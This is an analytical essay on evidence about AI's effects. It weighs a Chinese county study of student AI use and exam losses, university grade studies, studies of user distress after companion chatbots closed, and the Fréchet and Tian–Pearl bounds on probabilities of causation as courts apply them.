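Strömberg and colleagues asked most of the secondary students in one Chinese county when they started using AI, then linked the answers to homework records, monthly exams and the entrance exams that decide which high school or university a student can attend. The students started at different times by choice, not because of an outside event, so this is not a natural experiment in the strict sense. But the records follow some students for three school years and include closed-book exams, whereas the study of ChatGPT outages covered a single semester and had only homework grades.

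### One county, nine schools

The county is in central China and has more than a million people. In late June 2025, its education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled. Teachers sent the survey to each class's chat group and told students to check the registration dates in their AI apps before answering. Hardly anyone reported using generative AI in September 2022, but about 80% had used it by June 2025. Uptake sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

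The exam data span 30 school months, from September 2022 to June 2025. Only students in grades 9 and 12 have records for all 30, because the bureau supplied records only from each student's current school. Scores are given as percentages of the average score among students not yet using AI. If that average is 70 marks, a 20% fall is 14 marks.

Strömberg and colleagues used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, with students who had never used AI by June 2025 as the comparison group.

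| Outcome | 6 to 10 months after starting | All months after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | +11% |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exam score | −20% | −13% |

Students who took up AI spent 64 minutes on an assignment beforehand and about 45 minutes six months later. Their exam scores fell for roughly six months and then levelled off. The 95% interval for the exam loss is about 19% to 21%, so sampling error is very small and any serious doubt about the result has to concern the design or the data.

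A standard two-way fixed effects regression estimates the exam loss over all months at 10% instead of 13%, probably because it compares later starters with students who were already using AI. For months 6 to 10, when the decline has levelled off, the two methods' estimates agree.

In another, less convincing check, Strömberg and colleagues report expanding the comparison group to include students who had not yet started using AI. The results match the originals to two decimal places for all three outcomes, including the standard errors. Adding thousands of students should have changed at least some of those digits, so the software may have run the same comparison twice.

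### Entrance exams: 24%, 18% or 7%

Grade 9 students take the Zhongkao, which sorts them into vocational schools and high schools of different quality. Grade 12 students take the Gaokao, the only factor in college admission. The 24% and 18% losses reported in the news apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years before the exam.

| Estimated effect, June 2025 | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
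|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam, all users | −7% | −7% |
| Entrance exam, users for two years or more | −24% | −18% |
| Monthly exam, all users | −14% | −11% |
| Monthly exam, users for two years or more | −21% | −14% |

Strömberg and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two rows to what the exams cover. Monthly exams test recent lessons, while entrance exams draw on several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material without it.

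Commentators have often left out the qualification. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a commentary by Gabriel Demombynes, gives the 18% and 24% as the effect of student AI use in general. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that overall performance on the high school exam fell by 24%. About 78% of the students who took the entrance exams used AI, and they lost 7% on average, so the loss across all students was between 5% and 6%.

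The entrance-exam estimates also come from a weaker design. Each student took the entrance exam only once, so nobody can check whether the scores of users and never-users were already diverging. The researchers used the last monthly exam before a student took up AI as the "before" score, but that exam is easier and narrower. This works only if monthly scores translate into entrance-exam scores in the same way for both groups. That is doubtful for early starters, who tended to be stronger students. Students from the top third of the class started two to three months sooner than those from the bottom third.

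A second method, which adjusts for an earlier exam score, gives an average loss of about 5% on both exams. Students who later used AI had done no better or worse on the high school exam of June 2022 than students who never used it. These results support the estimate of an average loss but provide little evidence about the early starters, who were a small minority of users.

The two-year build-up comes from comparing different students, not from tracking the same students' entrance-exam scores over two years. Students who had started using AI long ago did worse in June 2025 than those who had started recently, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

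### What were students using in October 2022?

Students' recollections of when they took up AI avoid the error in the studies of scientists, because a student's exam scores don't mechanically determine the date she reports. But she may misremember, and Strömberg and colleagues could not verify whether students had checked their apps.

They argue that errors in the reported dates would show up in the data. If many students had reported a date that was too late, their homework times and exam scores would have begun to change before that date, and neither did. If students reported the day they opened an account but began using it seriously only months later, the effect would seem to build up slowly. That might explain part of the six-month decline, but it would not change the size of the eventual loss.

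The homework platform logged when students opened and submitted each assignment, which provides an independent check on their survey answers. Completion times dropped after the dates when students said they started using AI, as expected if those dates were accurate. Few students probably hid their AI use, even though the survey came through their teachers. Those who reported using AI often finished in 20 to 50 minutes, faster than any student who denied using it.

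The earliest dates are much harder to believe. In early 2023, students who said they had been using AI for five months had already lost about 25%, the largest loss at any point in the study. They would have started in the autumn of 2022. Strömberg and colleagues note that some Chinese students reached ChatGPT by VPN, but it came out only on November 30 of that year, barely three months before these losses appeared.

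If these students had started using AI a year later, their scores should not have fallen by early 2023, so wrong dates alone can't explain the drop. The students may have counted as AI older homework apps that look up the answer to a photographed question, in which case the drop is real but generative AI did not cause it. Otherwise, something else lowered their scores.

The headline entrance-exam figures depend on students who reported starting before September 2023, because anyone with two years of use by June 2025 had started by June 2023. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the survey, did not launch until August 2023, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at the end of that month. The 20% loss in monthly exams depends less on these students, since few students started before 2024. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much they affect the results.

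### When something else goes wrong

Before they started using AI, future users scored within about 0.2% of never-users, and the two groups' scores moved together. If the groups had then drifted apart by that much every month, the gap would have grown by only 2 percentage points after ten months. Their recorded family backgrounds were also similar, although the income records look wrong. About three quarters of families have a listed income below 1,000 yuan a month, in a county with a monthly output of roughly 3,500 yuan per person.

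Flat trends before students started using AI cannot rule out another problem that began in the same month. The World Bank commentary gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children's results often drop sharply, and the children might also turn to AI because nobody at home can help them.

Strömberg and colleagues reply that such troubles would hurt non-users too, and that only five non-users in the whole sample fell by more than 20%. This argument is most persuasive for 2022 and 2023, when nearly everyone was a non-user and a family crisis would usually have struck someone without AI. A note to one of their graphs gives a different count of 4 falls of 12% or more among 212,370 observations. The two counts are inconsistent, since anyone who fell by more than 20% also fell by more than 12%, but large falls were extremely rare on either count.

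Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose one user in ten started because of a crisis that would have lowered their scores by 20% anyway. Those crises would account for 2 points of the estimated 20% loss, leaving a true loss of 18%. To account for half of the loss, they would have had to affect half of all users. The World Bank commentary also concludes that shocks probably played a very minor part and that the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

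Yet it is strange that large falls were so rare. A 20% drop in a single subject was fairly common among non-users, occurring in about 4% of monthly observations. Illness, a parent's departure or a loss of interest should lower scores in all subjects together, but this almost never happened among thousands of teenagers over three years. If parents' migration does as much damage as described in the World Bank commentary, the records should contain many such cases. Averaging over seven to nine subjects and several months smooths the scores, but it would not hide a lasting decline in every subject.

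Students who started using AI in January 2025 provide better evidence against the personal-crisis explanation, and they are the closest the study comes to a natural experiment. DeepSeek released its R1 model that month and uptake jumped, which personal crises can't explain. By June, these students had lost about 16%, which suggests that most of the loss is not due to students turning to AI in a crisis. Comparing students who started in months when a model launched with those who started in other months would test this directly.

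The loss shrank from 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, which Strömberg and colleagues interpret as a sign that students or teachers were adapting. It shrank similarly among students who said they had started using AI in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI doesn't explain the decline. But a group hit by a temporary problem in late 2022 would also have recovered over time.

Teachers write and mark the monthly exams, and they might have made them easier as their classes fell behind. The researchers therefore also looked at exams shared by all schools in the county, where users' scores fell by about 23%. They found no sign that AI use affected classmates who didn't use it. If all of a non-user's classmates went from not using AI to using it, the non-user's score would change by an estimated −1.1%, with an interval of roughly −3% to +1%.

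### A loss too large for the hours

A fall of 20% equals 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank commentary calls extraordinarily large. It would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues got 1.4 by dividing the fall by the spread of all scores in the study, which AI had already widened. Measured against the smaller spread of September 2022, the loss is 1.8 to 2 standard deviations.

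The World Bank commentary cites a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations, less than a quarter the size of the Chinese loss. This comparison exaggerates the difference if the Nigerian study tested a single subject, because students' averages over many subjects vary less than their scores in any one subject, so the same loss is larger when measured in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the Chinese loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, and the Nigerian gain is more than a third of that.

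Strömberg and colleagues prefer to compare percentages. They cite a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot that gave direct answers. Those students scored 17% lower on a closed-book test in the same session. The trial shows that copying answers can do this much damage to what students retain from a single lesson, but not that the damage spreads to every subject and lasts for months.

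Unlike the Chinese result, Contractor and Reyes' trial showed gains, but its students were studying under supervision and had no homework to finish. Outside China, FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study of millions of student interactions with the mathematics platform ALEKS, in which many students seemed to finish assignments faster and learn less. This is in the same direction as the Chinese result.

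The time saved also seems too small to explain a 20% fall in exam scores. Users spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, a cut of 5% to 6% in their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues argue that doing exercises teaches more per hour than most other study, that students probably used AI for other schoolwork as well, and that those who skip the practice take in less of the next lesson. Each explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured none of them.

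Subject-by-subject copying also does not account for the pattern of losses across subjects. The largest losses, averaging 27%, came in social science subjects such as politics and geography, while English, for which 55% of students used AI, showed a loss of 17%. Only 30% to 40% of students, at most half of all users, said they used AI for subjects other than mathematics and English. If the harm in social science subjects fell only on students who used AI for them, those students must have lost more than half of their marks. Perhaps users neglected the less important subjects altogether once homework was easy, or perhaps the survey missed much of their use.

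### The users who lost little

After more than five months with AI, 81% of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, which Strömberg and colleagues call homework outsourcing. Half of all users took under 45 minutes, which they call full outsourcing. Riley says these students had essentially stopped doing their homework independently. That may be true, but the researchers inferred it from short times and high marks, and never saw what students asked a chatbot.

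The other 19% spent about as long on homework as non-users. They got higher homework marks and similar exam scores, and they had not been stronger students beforehand. The researchers grouped users by what they did after they started using AI, and whatever makes a student rush her homework can also lower her exam scores, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is harmless to anyone who keeps putting in the time. The researchers warn against reading the link between time and scores as causal. They also point out that making students spend longer on homework would help only if the problem is lack of time, not if students don't know how to learn with a chatbot.

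Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. Heavier use may have caused the larger loss, but the same pattern would appear if some students lost interest in school and used AI more as a result.

The evidence makes it likely that AI use lowered these students' exam scores. The estimated 16% loss for students who started in January 2025 is more credible than the larger estimates for earlier starters, because a product launch led many of the January group to start. The true loss might still be smaller, and the unexplained features of the data make it unclear by how much. The data also come from only one county, so it is unclear how far the result applies elsewhere.

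### Better grades without better learning

Among students who didn't use AI, those with higher homework marks also did better in exams. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks tended to have the lowest exam scores, so a parent or teacher who saw only the homework would have thought that a struggling student was doing well.

A similar problem may be affecting university grades. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses published before ChatGPT's release to measure each course's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that involved writing or coding, then compared grades in more and less exposed courses before and after the release. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in exposed courses.

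That figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with one that has neither. In the average course, these tasks made up 24% of the total, which implies a rise of 0.24 × 13 ≈ 3 points. The actual share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

If AI had helped students learn more, grades should have risen both in courses that relied on homework and in those that relied on supervised exams. Chirikov found almost no effect of exposure in courses where homework counted for little, and an effect 16 points larger where it counted for more (interval about 4 to 29 points). The share of oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student, made no difference to grades. This pattern is consistent with students handing in AI's work, but Chirikov did not measure learning separately.

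Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, used a similar design at the University of Michigan and found no robust effect. They treated courses as more exposed to AI if more of the grade came from unsupervised work. The result depended on how they handled the pandemic, which had disrupted teaching and grading from 2020 to 2022. Grades in the more exposed courses did not change detectably from 2016 to 2019 levels, which are the right baseline if the pandemic's effects were gone by 2023. They rose slightly from pandemic levels, which are the right baseline if those effects persisted in full. The choice of baseline matters less in Chirikov's data, where grades in more and less exposed courses had moved together from 2018 to 2022.

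The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on the four-point grade scale, while Chirikov estimates a rise of 0.12 points for a fully exposed course. The studies measure exposure differently, but on a common scale most of the Michigan estimates are statistically indistinguishable from Chirikov's.

Stable grades don't prove that students learned as much as before. Michigan's instructors had been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic, which could keep grades steady even if students were learning less from their homework. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also found that test scores from before college predicted grades in the exposed courses about as well as they had before ChatGPT. Students' rankings by grade therefore stayed much the same, but that could also happen if everyone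 had learned less. Universities could check for a shared loss by giving students the same supervised exam that an earlier class took before ChatGPT.

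## Companion chatbots that closed or shut users out

Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or confidant, and some people talk to the same one every day for months or years. When a company closes its service or bars certain users, the people affected lose access whether they want to or not. This avoids one problem with the Chinese school data, where students chose when to start using AI. Most research on these losses relies on what users wrote online before and after them.

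### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for cases where a company's changes had disrupted people's existing relationships with a chatbot. They searched the web and the news for the name of each of 79 apps with at least a million downloads on Google's app store, together with words such as "ban", "remove" and "shut down". A second search covered services that had already left the store. They found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of these, users lost a whole service, a character or a model. The rest included limits on chat time and stricter content filters.

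The list includes events in which users lost access to their companion altogether, and other changes only if there was a record of users objecting to them. It therefore omits changes that users ignored or welcomed, so the average effect is probably larger than that of a typical change.

Nineteen events had a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities about the affected chatbots, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. To measure distress, they used text classifiers that earlier researchers had trained on Reddit communities about anxiety, depression, stress and suicidal thoughts. They used another classifier to detect loneliness, and a word list to score how positive and emotionally intense the language of grief was. The main outcome was the daily share of a community's posts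 that a classifier flagged.

The design is an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far the outcome departs from it afterwards. To allow for changes in the general mood, Do and colleagues also used daily scores from three other Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. These communities serve as a partial comparison group, but they aren't made up of people who kept a companion chatbot.

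| Average change when a disruption began | Odds of a flagged post | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

These changes are modest. If a classifier flagged 10% of posts as suicidal before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would raise that to about 11%. Grief language also became more intense, while depression and loneliness showed no clear average change. Do and colleagues reported results whose direction was probably right, aiming for no more than 5% of them to have the wrong direction. This test is more lenient than the usual one, so they included suicidal expression even though its interval contains zero.

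Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, the initial rise would take 15 days to disappear, one day longer than the period the data cover. Anxiety and suicidal expression showed no clear average decline within the two weeks, so the study can't show whether the distress lasted weeks or months.

### Flagged posts and distressed people

Do and colleagues classed 22 of the 30 events as more severe because they removed or greatly restricted something the relationship depended on, such as the character itself or romantic conversation. Relative to the earlier trend, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher after these events than after the others. If the 19 analysed events were divided in the same proportion as the 30, the odds rose by about 23% after the severe events and fell by about 15% after the mild ones. A surge in complaints about bugs could explain the fall by shrinking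 the share of every other kind of post, whereas it is hard to see why a software update would make people less suicidal.

It is just as easy to overestimate distress. The odds of anxiety are the number of posts flagged for anxiety divided by the number of unflagged posts. If people who weren't anxious lost interest in the forum and wrote 9% fewer posts, the odds would rise by 10% without anyone feeling worse. If the most distressed people left instead, the remaining posts would understate how distressed those former members were.

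The classifiers also make mistakes, with a reported accuracy of about 90%. If 2% of posts really express suicidal thoughts and a classifier is right nine times in ten about both kinds of post, it flags 11.6% of all posts, and about five in six of those flags are false alarms. The number of false alarms may also rise after a closure, because people then write about different things. Someone who complains that a company "killed" her companion may use the same words as people on a suicide forum without being suicidal.

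News coverage can have the same effect. The companion service Character.AI restricted teenagers' use after a 14-year-old user's suicide brought legal and regulatory pressure, and people who discuss that history will write about suicide. Comparison with forums about films and Alexa can't correct for this, because their users have little reason to discuss the story.

In one of the grief results, the language of grief became more positive after the more severe events, which suggests that the word list has its own problems. People who have lost a companion may write more about love and happy memories, which a word list would score as good feeling.

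### Replika's two losses

On February 2, 2023, eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) that the app did not check users' ages and gave children unsuitable replies. Luka blocked the app and its website in Italy. It also removed erotic role-play, which had been a paid feature, for users everywhere.

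The worldwide change is the better studied of the two. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change, but had fallen by 1 point over the same dates in 2022. The comparison with 2022 accounts for ordinary seasonal changes but not for other events of early 2023.

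The number of posts also rose from 93 a day to 374, so the people writing in February may not have been the same as those writing in January. Posts with words that suggested a mental health problem increased from 4 in 33 days to 63 in 26 days. Posts that mentioned a refund increased from 3 to 321, so much of the negative feeling may have been anger from dissatisfied customers. When De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly mentioned one, and nearly all of those linked it to changes in Replika. So some users reported real distress, but counting posts by their words alone would exaggerate how many.

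The posts came from 3,784 accounts, about one for every 660 of Replika's 2.5 million active users. People who discuss a companion on a forum are probably more attached to it than other users are. De Freitas and colleagues accept that these data can't establish causation, and they added an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold and rejecting, and others imagined one that changed nothing. The first group rated how much they expected to mourn at 51 out of 100, and the second at 8. An option to restore the old companion lowered the first rating from 51 to 39. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but people can be wrong about how they will feel and for how long.

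Nobody seems to have measured how the Italian users fared against a comparison group, although the events would allow it. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their original companions, including the erotic role-play. The service was still closed in Italy in mid-July, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). For more than three months, only long-standing users outside Italy, such as those in Spain or France, could have their old companions back. A researcher would need to know where users lived and which of them had got around the block. April would be a poor month to study, because ChatGPT was also unavailable in Italy for most of it.

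### A closure with a week's notice

The companion app Soulmate closed for everyone in September 2023. Its users had about a week's warning, as Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. *Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) reports the answers 58 of them gave to open questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another service.

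Banks's study had no comparison group and no answers from before the announcement. It shows how some people experienced the loss, but not how much their wellbeing changed or how common severe distress was. No study of Soulmate seems to have compared its users' wellbeing with that of people who kept a companion.

A warning also makes the event harder to date, because users may react before the closure. Felix, a Finnish user whom Dawson (2023) interviewed for *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?*, refused to accept the closure and told his companion he had to rescue her by moving her elsewhere. If users are most upset on the day of the announcement, a study that dates the event from the closure will understate the effect. Do and colleagues used one start date for each event, so a warning could appear to reduce distress in their data when it only made the distress start earlier. They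 found no clear difference in the immediate reaction between events with and without adequate notice.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets users talk to millions of characters that other users have created. On October 29, 2025, it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company first limited them to two hours of it a day, then removed it by November 25, while adults kept their access. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million people.

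An age limit creates an unusually good comparison group for a difference-in-differences study, because seventeen-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds are alike in most respects and both could use the service before November. So far, however, the published research on the limit appears to be qualitative. Interviews and posts show that the loss distressed some teenagers, and that others objected to losing emotional support and creative play along with sexual content.

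Minors who give false ages to keep their access would weaken the comparison with adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young Character.AI users, describes the service's age checks as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that minors still get in. Stricter checks can drive adults away. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user of a companion platform describes leaving because it asked for a face scan. If many adults do the same, some of the comparison group has lost the chatbot too.

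Do and colleagues could not determine whether such limits affected young people more severely than closures affected adults. They classed 9 of their 30 events as affecting vulnerable users, such as children or people with mental health conditions, and found no clear difference between reactions to these events and to the others. With so few events, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

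### The cost of losing a companion and the effect of having one

In July 2026, new Chinese rules against services that cause emotional dependence led the chatbot Doubao to remove its user-made characters. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes two users who grieved when their characters disappeared. Li, a 24-year-old student, said hers had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Chen had modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend, and after 35,000 messages, talking to it had become an addiction that kept her from moving on. Even with a perfect comparison group, a study of distress would count both women in the same way, without distinguishing the loss of a helpful companion from the loss of a harmful one.

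The effect of using a companion chatbot is the difference between how a person does with it and how they would have done if they had never started. The effect of withdrawal is the difference between how they do just after losing it and how they would have done if they still had it. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for four people whose scores would have stayed the same if the companion had remained available.

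| | Never started | While using | Soon after closure | Effect of use | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use helped, withdrawal hurt | 5 | 7 | 4 | +2 | −3 |
| Use helped, withdrawal relieved | 5 | 6 | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| Use harmed, withdrawal hurt | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Use harmed, withdrawal relieved | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | +1 |

Li's account fits the first row, and Chen's fits the third. The second row could be a widower whose companion helped him through the worst months but who now keeps talking to it mainly out of guilt. The fourth could be someone who wanted to stop and couldn't. A study of a closure can estimate only the last column, where one −3 belongs to a person the companion helped and the other to a person it harmed. Smokers also tend to feel worse for a while after they quit, which doesn't show that smoking was good for them.

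People in the second and fourth rows are also the hardest to find. Someone who feels relieved has little reason to stay on a forum about the chatbot or to talk to a journalist about grief. Researchers can't learn about them from people who chose to quit either, because Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that users who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure than those who had the ending forced on them.

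Following people for longer would help show whether using the companion had helped or harmed them. If past use has no lasting effect, both people with a withdrawal effect of −3 eventually return to 5. The first is then 2 points worse off than while using the companion, so use had helped, and the third is 1 point better off, so use had harmed. Two weeks of Reddit posts cover too short a period to measure this long-run change. Even a year might not be enough for someone who drifted away from friends while using the chatbot, or who gained lasting confidence from it.

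The distinction matters to a government considering a ban. Suppose the person in the third row spends one month at 1 and then recovers to 5. She loses 3 points in the first month and gains 1 each month after, so she breaks even four months after the closure, while the person in the first row never breaks even. A gradual withdrawal or a way to save old conversations might reduce the first month's loss in both cases, but would not change whether the closure was a good idea in the long run.

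Evidence about the effects of using a companion has to come from people who start using one, and it is mixed. Do and colleagues cite experiments in which companions reduced loneliness under some conditions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes research by several of the same authors, who found that users valued the emotional support but showed increasing signs of distress in their posts. People often turn to a companion when their lives are getting worse, so the chatbot may not have caused the increase.

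Character.AI's age limit could also help, because users now gain access to open-ended chat when they turn 18. Researchers could compare users' wellbeing shortly before and after that birthday, then subtract the same difference for people who turned 18 before the limit existed. This would remove the usual effects of becoming an adult, such as leaving school. The method would work only if most users had given their real age. Many would also be returning to a chatbot they had used before the limit.

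## What these estimates can say about one person's life

When a companion chatbot closes, one user may suffer while another feels relieved, and a study that averages over both may find no change. Better data would not solve this, because nobody can observe the same person with and without access at the same time.

### How many students did the chatbot help?

Suppose a university gives a random half of the students on a course access to a chatbot. Of the students without access, 60% finish the course, and of those with access, 66% do. The average effect is 6 percentage points. The students fall into four types, and the results fit very different mixtures of them:

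| Type of student | Finishes with access | Finishes without access | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finishes | Yes | Yes | 60% | 26% |
| Helped | Yes | No | 6% | 40% |
| Harmed | No | Yes | 0% | 34% |
| Never finishes | No | No | 34% | 0% |

Both mixtures produce exactly 66% with access and 60% without. The chatbot makes no difference to 94% of students in the first mixture, but in the second it changes the outcome for 74% of them, helping 40% and harming 34%. Enrolling more students, even a million, would not show which mixture is correct.

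The limits come from the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They give the range for how often two events happen together when we know only how often each one happens:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

A student is helped if she would finish with access (A, 66%) and would not finish without it (B, 40%). Those percentages add up to 106%, so they must overlap by at least 6%, and the overlap can't exceed the smaller one, 40%. If p₁ is the share who finish with access and p₀ the share who finish without it, then

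max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The share of people harmed is always the share helped minus the average effect, which is 6 points here. If the average effect were zero, as many people would be harmed as helped, and that could be a large number. For this reason, *What's the Harm?* (2022) argues against calling a change harmless just because its average effect is zero.

### Did this student need it?

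Take one student who had access and finished. The probability that she would not have finished without it is the "probability of necessity", which courts and epidemiologists usually call the probability of causation. Of every 100 students with access, 66 finish, and between 6 and 40 of those needed the chatbot. The probability for her is therefore between 6 ÷ 66 = 9% and 40 ÷ 66 = 61%. In general,

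max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives these limits, which the pair first published in 2000. The limits hold when access is as good as random, and narrowing them requires further data or assumptions.

One such assumption is that access never harms anyone, which makes the probability exactly 9%. This is the lowest possible figure because, for each student the chatbot harms, it must help one more to keep the average effect at 6 points. The more students it harms, the more likely it is that a student who finished needed it.

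The assumption is doubtful for chatbots. A student can use one to understand the exercises or to avoid doing them. At Alibaba, the assistant saved agents time on average but lowered the best agents' ratings.

Data on what people do when they can choose may narrow the range much further. Suppose everyone in an otherwise identical class of 100 is free to use the chatbot. Half do, and 45 of them finish. Of the 50 who don't, 35 finish. Judging by the experiment, only 60 students would finish if nobody had access. Non-users would be unaffected, so 35 of those 60 would be non-users and the other 25 would be current users. The chatbot therefore raises the number of users who finish from 25 to 45, so at least 20 of the 45 needed it to finish. At most 25 did, because only 25 of the 50 users would have failed without it. The probability that a user who finished needed the chatbot is now between 44%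 and 56%.

The same data show that the chatbot would harm some students. If access never harmed anyone, the share finishing under free choice would lie between 60% (nobody has access) and 66% (everybody has it). It is 80%, because students who avoid the chatbot tend to do better without it. Tian and Pearl describe this comparison as a simple test of the no-harm assumption.

Researchers could get the figure for a class in which nobody has access from a complete ban, and the other figures from ordinary records. They could have calculated a range like this for ChatGPT users in Italy if they had known who used the chatbot before the ban and nobody had evaded it.

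### What subgroups can narrow

Researchers can also split the students into groups and calculate the limits for each group. The table shows two ways of splitting the same class in half. In both, the class average is 60% without access and 66% with it.

| Group | Finish without access | Finish with access | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40% | 60% | 20% to 60% | 0% to 40% |
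| Experienced students | 80% | 72% | 0% to 20% | 8% to 28% |
| **Whole class, split by experience** | 60% | 66% | 10% to 40% | 4% to 34% |
| Low earlier marks | 25% | 35% | 10% to 35% | 0% to 25% |
| High earlier marks | 95% | 97% | 2% to 5% | 0% to 3% |
| **Whole class, split by marks** | 60% | 66% | 6% to 20% | 0% to 14% |

Splitting the class by experience raises the minimum share of students harmed by the chatbot to 4%. The average effect is positive in one group and negative in the other, so the overall average had hidden this harm. Splitting by marks lowers the maximum instead. Nearly all students with high marks finish with or without the chatbot, so it can change the result for very few of them.

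The range for one person can be wide even within a subgroup. For an experienced student who finished with access, the probability that she needed it to finish is at most 28%. For a beginner who finished with access, it is between 33% and 100%, a wider range than before students were split by experience. Two beginners with identical records may respond in opposite ways, and no subgroup estimate can reveal that. The least skilled fifth of support agents solved 36% more problems with an AI assistant, but some of them may have gained nothing or got worse.

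Finer groups help only while each contains enough people. If 1,000 students fall into 50 groups, each group has about ten students with access and ten without, so the standard error of the difference between the two is about 22 percentage points.

The characteristics must also be ones that the tool could not have changed, a condition that *Causality in the Can* (2024) states for its version of the bounds. Researchers therefore can't group the Chinese students by how long they spent on homework after they started using AI. Knowing how the tool works can also narrow the range by ruling out some mixtures of people. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a method for doing this when researchers know only part of the causal process.

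### General and specific causation

Courts face the same problem when someone claims that a product injured them. They distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it harmed this claimant. The distinction matters for pending lawsuits over individual harms blamed on chatbots, including those over the fatal overdose in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) and the suicide in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), and three that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed against OpenAI in October.

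*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) illustrates the distinction with a case against Pfizer, in which more than 3,000 women claimed that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court found that the women had not established general causation for daily doses of 10 to 40 milligrams, but was willing to consider it for 80 milligrams. It also found no proof of specific causation for the two women whose cases served as tests.

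Studies of groups mainly address general causation, meaning whether an exposure can cause a harm at all. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, says that using such studies to decide what caused one claimant's illness goes beyond the limits of epidemiology. Courts still use them this way. Many have taken the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", to require a relative risk above 2, meaning that the harm is more than twice as common among people exposed to the product as among people who were not.

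The rule follows from the lower limit on the probability of causation, also written as 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk. At a relative risk of 2, that limit is 50%. Green and colleagues cite early research in which smokers of 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers, which gives a lower limit of 90%. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list of American rulings on the legal blog Schachtman Law, includes a 2001 case against Baxter Healthcare. The federal court in that case excluded an expert's opinion and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2.

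But 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk is only a minimum for the probability of causation. In the course example, the relative risk is 66 ÷ 60 = 1.1, which gives a minimum of 9%, but the true probability could be as high as 61%. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that treating the two figures as equal without qualification is one of the most common errors among expert witnesses and has found its way into judicial precedents. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, states that a court cannot tell from a relative risk below 2 alone whether causation is more likely than not.

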